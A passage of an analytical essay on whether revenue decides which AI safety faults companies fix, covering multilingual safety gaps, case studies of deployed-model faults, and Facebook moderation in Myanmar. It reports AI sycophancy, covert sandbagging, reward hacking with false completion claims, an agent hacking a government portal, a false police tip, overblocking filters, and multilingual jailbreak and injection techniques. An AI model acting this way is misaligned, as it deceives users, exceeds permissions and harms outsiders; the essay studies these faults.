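The two papers' findings can both be true. Detecting that a request in Khmer is about making a bomb is easier than judging which of two Khmer answers is more careful, and a reward model has to do the latter. If its scores in Khmer were close to random, that would help explain what Aziz and colleagues found. Safety training would link harm to refusal strongly in English, where the scores are informative, but only weakly in Khmer, where the link would have to carry over from English.

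Lucas and colleagues go too far when they call later corrections "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages. The repair with 64 examples is a later correction, and it worked fairly well because it needed no reward model.

Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety filters on 50 dialects of English, reasoning that a gap between dialects could not come from translation or an unfamiliar script. Without extra training, the filters were right 82.8 percent of the time in standard American English and 67.1 percent on average in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, although the filters still missed harmful content about 6 points more often for six of the dialect communities. Lucas and colleagues treat the remaining difference as proof that pretraining limits what later training can do. It seems at least as important that later training removed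 nearly all of the overall gap. English dialects are an easy case, though, because the filters already worked in English.

Lucas and colleagues want companies to include safety examples in pretraining, which they say reduces harm by 78 to 89 percent. They describe this as costly, but they also say it requires orders of magnitude less safety text than the general text used in pretraining. A company would therefore not have to wait for much more Khmer text to appear on the web.

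Difficulty is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving problems with refusals unfixed than the scarcity of text suggests, though it is still a good explanation for other faults. Strengthening a harmfulness signal can't teach a model the Zulu medical terms it never learned. It also wouldn't have helped the model that mistook a rat poison for a locust, because nothing in the question looked harmful.

The three models that Aziz and colleagues repaired came out in 2024, so their makers could not have used a method published in 2026. Leading closed models have reached similar refusal rates in English and in the few low-resource languages that MultiJail covers. The next releases from makers of open models will be a fairer test of their priorities. If those models still answer most harmful requests in Amharic now that a cheap partial repair is public, it will be hard to blame the scarcity of Amharic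 text.

### Forty-two languages for accuracy, seven for harm

Companies cannot prioritize gaps they have not measured, and the languages they test are a sign of what they care about. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on September 1, 2026. Anthropic measured the model's accuracy on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and on a second test in English and ten Indian languages. Its tests of single harmful requests covered 16 policy areas but only seven languages: English, French, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin Chinese.

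None of Anthropic's seven languages is low-resource by the measure Aziz and colleagues used. English, French, Mandarin and Russian are in their top group, and Arabic, Hindi and Korean are in their middle one. In their three small models, refusals of harmful requests fell by 9 points from the top group to the middle group, and by another 35 from the middle group to the low-resource languages. A company that tested those models only in Anthropic's seven languages would have missed the 35-point drop.

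Anthropic also publishes one combined figure for the seven languages. Without standing instructions or the extra filters Anthropic uses in practice, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of harmful requests. If each language had the same number of prompts and six of them scored 96 percent, the seventh would have scored about 87 percent. Anthropic likewise combines the results for all tested languages in its single-message tests on child safety and on suicide and self-harm. It doesn't name any languages for its tests of longer conversations, where the model did much worse without standing instructions.

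In the same tests, the cheap repair of adding the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on Claude.ai raised the harmless response rate from 94.67 to 99.53 percent, cutting unsafe responses by about nine tenths. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34 percent. These English instructions may well protect people who write in Hausa too, but Anthropic's published results aren't enough to confirm it. Developers who build their own products on the model have to write their own instructions, so a Hausa speaker who uses a local company's app depends partly on how carefully that company writes them.

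Labs have a legitimate reason to test accuracy in more languages than safety, because accuracy is easier to grade. A multiple-choice test comes with an answer key, so once it has been translated, a program can mark it in any language at almost no cost. A model's response to a harmful request is free text, which a person or an AI judge has to assess. In the joint test led by Singapore, AI judges often disagreed with human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

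But this cost can't fully explain why Anthropic stopped at seven languages. Three university researchers tested refusals in 23, using an AI judge and a human check of its work. Anthropic may also run tests that it doesn't publish. If it tests only those seven, it would be hard to defend the choice by arguing that the model is too weak in other languages to be dangerous. The upgraded Fable, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is almost as accurate in Yoruba as in English, so a harmful answer in Yoruba would probably be competent.

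Revenue doesn't explain the list well either. A company that chose its test languages by income would be unlikely to include Hindi and Arabic but leave out German, Japanese and Spanish. Numbers of speakers explain Hindi, Arabic and Mandarin better. Russian, Mandarin and Korean would also make sense for a company worried about hackers working for hostile states. The list also covers several scripts and language families, which would help test whether safeguards carry over from English. Anthropic does not explain its choice alongside the results, so these explanations are inferred only from which seven languages it lists.

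Published research has an even narrower focus. Lucas and colleagues screened 3,100 records and kept 207 studies of AI safety. Of these, 189 dealt only or mainly with English, and 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They cite a 2025 review by Yong and colleagues that found the same pattern. They searched only English-language publications, so they would have missed a safety study written in Indonesian or Swahili. Even so, they suspect that their count overstates how much attention low-resource languages get.

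Lucas and colleagues add that companies will "rationally underinvest" in smaller languages unless safety in them becomes a core requirement. That is plausible, but their survey can't establish it because it counts papers, many of them by academics who have no product to sell. An academic may work in English because the tests are in English and the reviewers and most readers use it. Research habits can still affect repairs at companies, since a developer who wants to test a model in Igala would find very little existing work to use.

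### Testing for attackers

The AI industry has started to argue for testing in more languages, mainly for security reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, makes this case in a brief dated July 7, 2026, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The Forum acknowledges that companies rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. It warns that attackers don't all work in English and that a model that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages.

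According to the Forum, an attacker can translate a forbidden request into a low-resource language, mix languages in a single prompt, write a language in a different script so that a filter fails to match it, or hide instructions in foreign-language text on a web page that an AI agent will read. The Forum says nobody yet knows whether the weakness lies mostly in the models or in the filters around them, and it advises companies to test the two separately because each needs a different repair.

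No company can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, so the Forum suggests tiers. A company would test its highest-priority languages in full, test a second group at a basic level, and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. The Forum's criteria for choosing languages include the number of speakers, the variety of scripts and language families, and the presence of dangerous groups, but not customers' income. For jailbreaks, the Forum wants wider coverage because "adversarial attacks can exploit any language even where ordinary usage is limited."

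This closely matches what the rule for repairs predicts for faults that outsiders can exploit. Speakers of low-revenue languages may benefit as well. A model that learns to refuse weapons requests in Igala might also refuse other harmful requests in that language, since the signal Aziz and colleagues found isn't specific to weapons. After calibration on a single example from IndoSafety, a test built around Indonesian culture, their best classifier for Gemma correctly sorted about 90 percent of the test's prompts. The version for Llama sorted only about 71 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so protection against local harms isn't automatic.

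Testing for security risks doesn't address other faults. The Forum wants tests to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. A model passes by that standard if its Hausa is too poor to explain how to make a weapon, and so does a model that describes rat poison as a kind of insect. The brief notes that the same answer can be more dangerous in some countries, for example where anyone can buy biological materials. But this too is about what an attacker could do with the answer, not whether a patient or a cook can rely on it.

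The Forum also doesn't ask companies to measure over-refusal, so a company could do well on these tests with a model that refuses harmless questions about chemistry in every small language. Lucas and colleagues propose a better standard, under which companies would publish both how often attacks succeed in each language and how often the model refuses requests that local people consider legitimate. They suggest testing 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each level of available text.

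The brief appeared eight weeks before the system card for Fable 5.1, which left little time for it to affect the card. Later system cards will be better evidence of companies' motives. If companies add Farsi and Ukrainian to their tests of harmful requests but not Hausa or Bengali, the most likely reason will be security. If they add German and Japanese first, revenue will look more important than it does now. Neither motive would easily explain a decision to start publishing over-refusal rates in Hausa.

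## Faults in deployed models that were repaired quickly, slowly or not at all

How a company handles a fault it already knows about is better evidence of its priorities than the languages it tests, which are only indirect evidence. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to compare several cases. Times in the table run from the day the fault first reached users or outsiders.

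| Fault | Who was harmed | Who was paying | What triggered the repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered its users (April 2025) | ChatGPT users | A small minority of them | User feedback and internal monitoring | 5 days |
| Claude Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help with AI development (June 2026) | AI developers and researchers | The same people | Public criticism | 2 days to announce a change |
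| Fable 5's filters blocked harmless requests (June 2026) | Programmers and people with medical or biology questions | The same people | Customer feedback, and a promise made at launch | 59 days for biology, 84 for cybersecurity, both partial |
| Coding models cheat on tests (2025 to now) | Programmers | The same people | Developers' own measurements | Reduced but not eliminated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip (July 2026) | Philadelphia police | Nobody | Anthropic's own discovery | 81 days until Anthropic told the police |
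| An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal (June 2026) | An Australian government agency | Nobody | OpenAI's own review | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency |
| Fable 5.1 gave more unsafe answers without standing instructions (September 2026) | Users of other companies' apps | The companies that build the apps | Anthropic's tests before release | Mostly repaired in Anthropic's own app before release, left in the model |
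| Kimi K3.1 Pro could help hackers (October 2026) | Possible victims of cyberattacks | Nobody | Moonshot's own decision | Reduced before release |

Paying customers did not always get quick repairs. The filters took two to three months to improve, and the cheating has lasted for more than a year. The 81 and 83 days for outsiders aren't strictly comparable with the other times, because they run until the company told the victim rather than until it repaired the model. The reasons for each delay are therefore more informative than its length.

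### A flattering model that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

The fault came partly from an attempt to please users. OpenAI trains its models to write answers that score well on several reward signals, and it had added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

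Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. If it has two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64, even though the scores from each signal haven't changed.

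Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and now calls that the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that the rollback finished overnight for free users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to finish it for paying users later that day. The difference of a few hours probably had technical causes, but OpenAI did not make free users wait for subscribers. The rollback also applied to every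 language at once.

Revenue could explain OpenAI's speed, since an irritating model may drive subscribers away, but so could the public complaints or the number of people affected. The case is more informative about why OpenAI released the faulty model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. This roughly fits the rule for repairs, because the company guarded more carefully against faults that an attacker could exploit than against faults that hurt the person using the model. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems such as sycophancy block a launch too.

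OpenAI also said in an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with faults that people notice only after a few weeks.

### Filters that blocked harmless work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for requests about topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, that the filters were stricter than ideal, and that some users would find them frustrating. Those users were mostly paying customers, since Anthropic sold access to the model through subscriptions and by the token.

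Anthropic improved the biology filter first. At launch it had blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's rules to spell out harmless uses, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and used the new rules to produce training data. Anthropic then retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. On August 7, 59 days after launch, Anthropic announced that the new version had cut the filter's switches to another model by about 85 percent. People who develop drugs or study viruses still couldn't use Fable for their professional work.

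Programmers had to wait for a fix until September 1, when Fable 5.1 came out. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the model partly as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. It promises Claude Code users about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted that by "improved" safeguards, Anthropic meant that users would be less likely to trigger them. Customers will agree that this is an improvement, but a drop in interruptions doesn't show whether the filter still blocks what it should.

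Part of the reduction came from a change in what Anthropic allows. Fable 5's filter had blocked requests to look for weaknesses in software. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for them when the user has the source code, as a program's own developers normally do. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work from those. Anthropic also reports that the new filter blocks purely defensive work, such as patching a known weakness, much less often than the old one did, though still more often than the filter on its Opus 5 model.

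The looser filter does not seem to have made attacks much easier. In Anthropic's test, an automated attacker could send the model up to 400 messages per attempt, and Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a general way around the safeguards. In four sessions its testers produced a working attack, but only by giving Fable innocent-looking parts of the job and using a weaker model for the dangerous steps.

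Revenue explains this repair well, because paying customers complained and Anthropic responded. But Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false alarms as quickly as it could, so it might have done the same without complaints. The repair took twelve weeks, perhaps partly because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after launch. Revenue may make a repair a priority, but telling defenders from attackers is still difficult, and the new filter still blocks some harmless work by these customers, who were among the company's most valuable.

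A fault in Fable 5 that affected a much smaller group got a much faster response. The model also came with a limit on requests to help develop large language models, which Anthropic hid from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still answer such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After criticism, the company told Fortune that it had made the wrong trade-off. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, a change Anthropic noted in its system card on June 11, two days after launch.

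Willison reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit, which is that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so it makes fewer mistakes and a company can release it sooner. Making the limit visible therefore disadvantaged other customers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the change would cause more false alarms until the filters improved.

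The income from three requests in 10,000 can hardly have forced such a quick reversal. Publicity is a better explanation, because AI developers and researchers have large audiences and strong opinions about AI products. Revenue may still have mattered indirectly, since any customer who knows that a company secretly weakens some answers may wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

### Cheating on programming tests

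Developers train coding models partly on tasks graded by running automated tests on the finished code. A model can score well by solving the task, but it can also cheat, for example by writing code that only returns the answers the tests check for. Researchers call this reward hacking. It has been a familiar problem with coding models since at least 2025, and it can be expensive for a customer who sees all the tests pass and deploys the software.

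Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop its models from cheating, since programmers are central to its business. The cheating continues, but Anthropic reports from a review of training data that Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards) tried to cheat less often than Mythos 5 and succeeded less often. It also reports that the new model is less likely to claim falsely that it has finished a task.

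Unlike speakers of neglected languages, the people affected by this fault pay well, and the company wants to keep them. The fault has still lasted more than a year. Lack of revenue can't be the reason, so the fault is probably hard to fix. A long delay in repairing a fault in Hausa or Zulu therefore would not prove, by itself, that a company cares less about those users.

### Accidents that hurt outsiders

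The next two cases happened while companies were testing or training models, and didn't involve customers. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators.

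Since the tip did little damage, it may not have seemed urgent. Fortune does not report when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it is unclear whether most of the 81 days were spent finding it or deciding what to do. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its October report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

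The Australian case is more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. After it failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, by finding a way to make the server run its commands without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

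Fifty-four days later, by August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in after a review of billions of training and test runs. On September 10, another 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

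The first delay is mostly a problem of detection. OpenAI had to find one event among billions, and nobody outside the company was watching this agent, whereas users noticed within days when GPT-4o began flattering them. Detection does not explain the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the break-in but Services Australia did not know that its server had a weakness and so could not repair it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had changed the standing instructions on the same day that it recognised the fault.

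OpenAI may have spent some of those 29 days checking what the agent had done. A company can also reverse its own update much more easily than it can explain a break-in to a foreign government. Fear of publicity may also have slowed OpenAI down. Publicity gives a company a reason to repair a fault that everyone can see, but it can also discourage the company from revealing one that nobody else has noticed. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response once the incident was public. OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

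Both victims were public bodies in rich countries, where reporters and politicians were ready to take up their complaints. A small clinic in Niger whose website had the same kind of break-in would probably have struggled more to get an apology, or even to reach the right person at OpenAI.

Fixes that companies make for their customers could also protect other people. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed in October to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. It also reports that Mythos 5.1, when given an impossible task, is much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to reach things outside its test environment. Cheating on a programming test looks like similar behaviour. If the two faults have a common cause, the training that makes coding models more honest would also protect government websites. But customers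 also like agents that don't give up easily, so trying to please them could make models more likely to work around restrictions.

### Safer in the app than through the programming interface

Anthropic measured a fault in Fable 5.1, published the result and released the model anyway. The model's harmless response rate was 94.67 percent through the programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products. Standing instructions raised it to 99.53 percent in Anthropic's own app.

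Through the interface, Fable 5.1 scored lower than all four recent Claude models in the comparison, which scored between 96.34 and 97.09 percent. In the app, it matched the best of them. The underlying model had become slightly less safe, but the app's standing instructions made up for it.

Most of the decline from Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the exact request but then give related practical details. In one test it declined to name a dose for injection, then described specifically how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly to catch as many potential problems as it can, and many of these answers discouraged drug use. A charity that works with drug users might prefer them to a flat refusal, so not all the answers Anthropic counted as harmful are clear failures.

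The results for long conversations about suicide and self-harm are harder to excuse. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60 percent of the test conversations through the developer interface and 94 percent in the app. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points, but smaller than the 34-point difference. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which may make it seem like a reasonable way to cope. Before launch, the company added a standing instruction against this to Claude.ai, which helped somewhat. It encouraged developers who use the interface to add similar safeguards.

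This pattern can still fit the revenue claim, even though Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and many of them use the interface, which has the less safe version. The people at risk are those who use the businesses' products, and they pay Anthropic nothing directly. A developer will soon notice if the model refuses harmless requests, but is much less likely to notice an occasional bad answer to someone in distress. Through the interface, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test.

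Anthropic could reasonably reply that developers want to write their own instructions, because a hospital and a games company need different ones. Anthropic reported the same kind of difference for Opus 5, so this division of labour seems to be regular practice rather than an oversight in one release. But a two-person company with a student app may not realise that it needs safety instructions.

### Choices that customers disliked

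Some decisions seem to contradict the claim that revenue decides what gets fixed, because a company gave up something customers would have paid for. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Security firms that attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses could have used the stronger version. The people the change protects could be anywhere and pay Moonshot nothing.

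The sacrifice was moderate, however. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot also lets people download many of its models, and it can't add a filter to a downloaded copy or take it back. For those models, it has to deal with dangerous abilities before release. Moonshot may have acted out of conviction, but it may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments.

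Anthropic's strict filters on Fable 5 are a clearer example, because the company said in advance that they would annoy customers. The biology filter blocked nearly all of biologists' questions. Anthropic later wrote that it had known this filter would frustrate legitimate users, but had accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

Whether the filters cost Anthropic money depends on what it would have done without them. If Anthropic would have released Fable 5 unfiltered, the filters lost the company some business. If it would have held the model back until it had more accurate filters, the filters brought in money, because the company could sell the model for other work in the meantime. Anthropic says the delay would have lasted weeks or months.

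A disaster that Fable 5 had helped cause might also have ruined Anthropic. In the rule for repairs, that threat is part of S, the effects on the company that come from people other than the affected users. Even a company with no moral convictions would give up some sales to avoid it. The filters show that a company will knowingly annoy its customers for the sake of safety, but not whether it acted on principle or to protect itself.

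Both decisions fit the rule for repairs because they concern dangers that could affect anyone, including people in rich countries. Neither required a company to spend money on a fault that hurts only low-revenue customers.

### Faults without a record

Seven of the eight cases involve Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that publishes little about its models will rarely appear in a comparison like this one, so the count does not show that these two have more faults than others. Anthropic, for example, publishes system cards of more than 200 pages. Legal pressure would also look more important in a set of cases like the disputes over Grok's image editing and over harm to minors, where regulators and courts have been more prominent.

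Some faults are found only because a company looks for them. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic discovered the three break-ins after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic announced this days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. If neither company had looked, outsiders might have concluded that such accidents did not happen.

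Leaving out unrepaired faults can also make companies look faster than they are. If a company repairs half of its faults within a week and never repairs the rest, its average repair time will be less than a week, because a fault that is still open has no repair time to include. The open faults are likely to differ from the repaired ones, because users will seldom notice many of them.

None of the eight faults is specific to a low-resource language. Companies may repair such faults without announcing it, know about them and leave them, or never hear of them. These cases cannot show which is true, although unannounced repairs would count against the revenue claim and leaving known faults unrepaired would support it.

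Companies' motives for a repair are uncertain even when the dates are clear. Most of the explanations come from the companies themselves, which wrote them for readers including customers, investors and regulators. Anthropic presented the looser cybersecurity filter as a response to customers in its product announcement, and emphasised in the system card published the same day that it was keeping a wide safety margin. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they don't show how much each consideration influenced the decision.

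A company could settle much of the question of how far revenue decides which faults get fixed by publishing when it found, disclosed and fixed each one, and which languages and kinds of customer were affected. Researchers could then compare faults that are similarly severe and hard to fix, including those still open. Some faults are too dangerous to describe before they are fixed, but a company could still report how many are open in each language, and for how long.

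## Content moderation outside the richest advertising markets

Social media companies had to protect people in many languages years before AI companies did, and leaks, reporters and regulators have revealed much more about their efforts. Facebook is the closest precedent because it offers one product almost everywhere, earns most of its money from a few rich regions, and does much of its safety work one language at a time. That work is mainly content moderation: finding posts that break the rules and removing them or limiting their spread.

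### Thirteen percent of the hours

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist, leaked internal company documents. The Wall Street Journal used them to report that Facebook employees and contractors had spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling or removing false and misleading content, and that only 13 percent of those hours went to content from outside the United States. The New York Times found the same split in a budget document, which allotted 87 percent of the time spent classifying misinformation to the United States. A Facebook spokesman replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's outside fact-checking partners, most of which were in other countries. Counting them would narrow the gap. The figures also cover only misinformation, so they don't show how Facebook divided its work on hate speech or threats.

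Facebook's revenue was concentrated too, though less so. AdExchanger's *Facebook's ARPU Tops $41 in North America* reports that the average user in the United States and Canada brought in $41.41 in the last quarter of 2019, against $13.21 in Europe. Facebook's results for that quarter give $3.57 in Asia-Pacific, $2.48 in the rest of the world and $8.52 worldwide. According to TechCentral, more than 90 percent of monthly users lived outside the United States and Canada, so the remaining tenth or so brought in a little under half of the revenue.

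If Facebook had divided its hours in proportion to revenue, the United States would have got about half of them rather than 87 percent. Revenue explains why the imbalance favoured the United States, but not why it was so large. Political pressure and publicity probably account for much of the rest, since American politicians and journalists had criticised Facebook over false news since the 2016 election, and 2020 was another election year.

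Another figure in the Journal's report supports the revenue explanation more directly. Outside the United States, Facebook spent almost three times as many hours on "brand safety", such as keeping advertisements away from posts that advertisers dislike, as on misinformation. That comes to about 1.2 million hours, against roughly 416,000. Facebook could evidently find people to review foreign content when the interests of its paying customers, the advertisers, were at risk.

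However, the richest market does not always keep the stronger safeguard. In April 2025, Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025) announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States but still rely on outside fact-checkers in the rest of the world. Meta took 39 percent of its 2025 revenue from customers in the United States and Canada. The change came after Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and politics is a more likely reason for it than revenue.

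### Too few people who could read Burmese

Facebook spread quickly through Myanmar. Only 1.1 percent of the population used the internet in 2012. After the government opened the phone market to competition the next year, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Many people used no other site, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In 2017 a military crackdown drove some 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. The following March, a United Nations investigator said people had used Facebook to incite violence and hatred against them.

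The table combines Reuters' figures with Facebook's count for November 2018, on the assumption that the number of users did not change between June and November.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 18 million | 180,000 |

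In 2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking content reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. Most reviewers of posts from Myanmar then worked in English, and a former reviewer in Manila told Reuters that they would answer "I don't know the language" and leave the decision to Facebook.

Facebook also had language and software problems in Myanmar that hiring reviewers alone would not have solved. Its form for reporting a post was at first in English, which most people there don't speak. More than 90 percent of phones in the country displayed Burmese with Zawgyi, a local system incompatible with the international standard. Su (2018) acknowledged in *Update on Myanmar* that this kept the phones' owners from properly reading Facebook's instructions. The incompatibility also made it harder for Facebook's software to recognise slurs. Facebook's translation tool rendered a call to kill every Rohingya in the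 country as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", although Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech.

Facebook was warned about the problem repeatedly. Aela Callan, a documentary maker, raised it with one of the company's vice presidents in November 2013. Activists and researchers sent examples throughout 2014, and in May 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, gave a talk about it at Facebook's headquarters. The company removed some of the pages they pointed out. But in one case activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that Facebook had rejected their report because they had reported a photograph instead of the comment above it.

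The cost was not a good reason to wait either. Reuters found that reviewers in Kuala Lumpur, where a contractor later moved the work, earned $850 to $1,000 a month. At the higher figure, 100 reviewers would cost $1.2 million a year in wages, or about 7 cents per user in Myanmar. Managers, offices and the contractor's profit would raise that, but Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. The economic theory of the marginal buyer explains the delay better. Facebook had almost no competition in Myanmar, so its users there had few alternatives, and hate speech cost it very little income regardless of how much each user brought in.

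Facebook came under more pressure over Myanmar in 2018. In April its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told American senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. In August it banned 20 military officials and organisations. Between 2015 and November 2018 the number of users in Myanmar grew about two and a half times, while the number of reviewers grew 25 times. Income from Myanmar seems unlikely to have caused that increase in reviewers.

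For its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, consulted about 60 people affected by or involved in the problem. It found that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to spread hatred and cause harm in Myanmar, and that posts were linked to violence offline, although nobody fully understood the relationship. Most of the people consulted thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) conceded on Facebook's behalf that the company had not done enough before 2018. The law blog Opinio Juris called the assessment "anodyne" in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), and the assessment does heavily emphasize Myanmar's laws, history and inexperience with the internet.

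BSR also foresaw that other countries would ask for local reviewers. It suggested that Facebook decide on these requests by the severity of the risk, Facebook's market share and its influence over the outcome, and did not include income per user among the criteria.

Facebook reported that in the last quarter of 2017 it found 13 percent of the posts it acted on for hate speech in Myanmar before any user reported them, and that this share rose to 63 percent by the third quarter of 2018. The measure leaves out every post that Facebook missed. A company that removed 100 hateful posts out of 10,000 and had found 63 of them itself would score 63 percent.

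Later tests suggest that the repair was partial. *New investigation shows Facebook approves ads containing hate speech inciting genocide* (Global Witness, March 2022) reported that Facebook had approved test advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, then followed 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026. More than half disappeared within a month, though users may have deleted some themselves. The group reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook accepted three of the reports and 15 percent of the appeals that followed, which left more than a third of the original posts online. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, so software may have closed them at a deadline without real review.

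The group found its posts mainly through searches, so they don't show how much hate speech Facebook removes overall. The group also notes that Facebook's removals of hateful posts fell sharply worldwide after the company relaxed enforcement in January 2025. A decision made for American reasons may have weakened protection in Myanmar as a side effect, but Meta publishes no figures by country that would show whether it did.

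### Moderation in four languages

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, has studied how platforms moderate Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua, a group of Indigenous Andean languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) is based on interviews with moderators, company staff and activists, and on a survey of 562 frequent social media users.

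Moderators for these languages often work for outsourcing firms, and those interviewed had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, or one every 25 to 36 seconds over seven working hours. Many also review posts from places they don't know well. A Tunisian may get posts from the Gulf, where the dialect and customs are different, and Kenyans handle most of the posts from Tanzania because the firms want to avoid the trouble of visas. Quechua moderators worked from rules drafted in Spanish, so they often had no rule for removing an insult that had no Spanish equivalent. Some users write in Quechua instead of Spanish because they have noticed that platforms often don't moderate it, much as an attacker may translate a forbidden request to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

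Platforms also remove too much, which is their version of over-refusal. In the survey, 57.8 percent of Tamil users and 22.4 percent of Kiswahili users said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. Some of those posts may have broken the rules. The survey also had no comparison group of English speakers, so it can't show that Tamil users fare worse than Americans.

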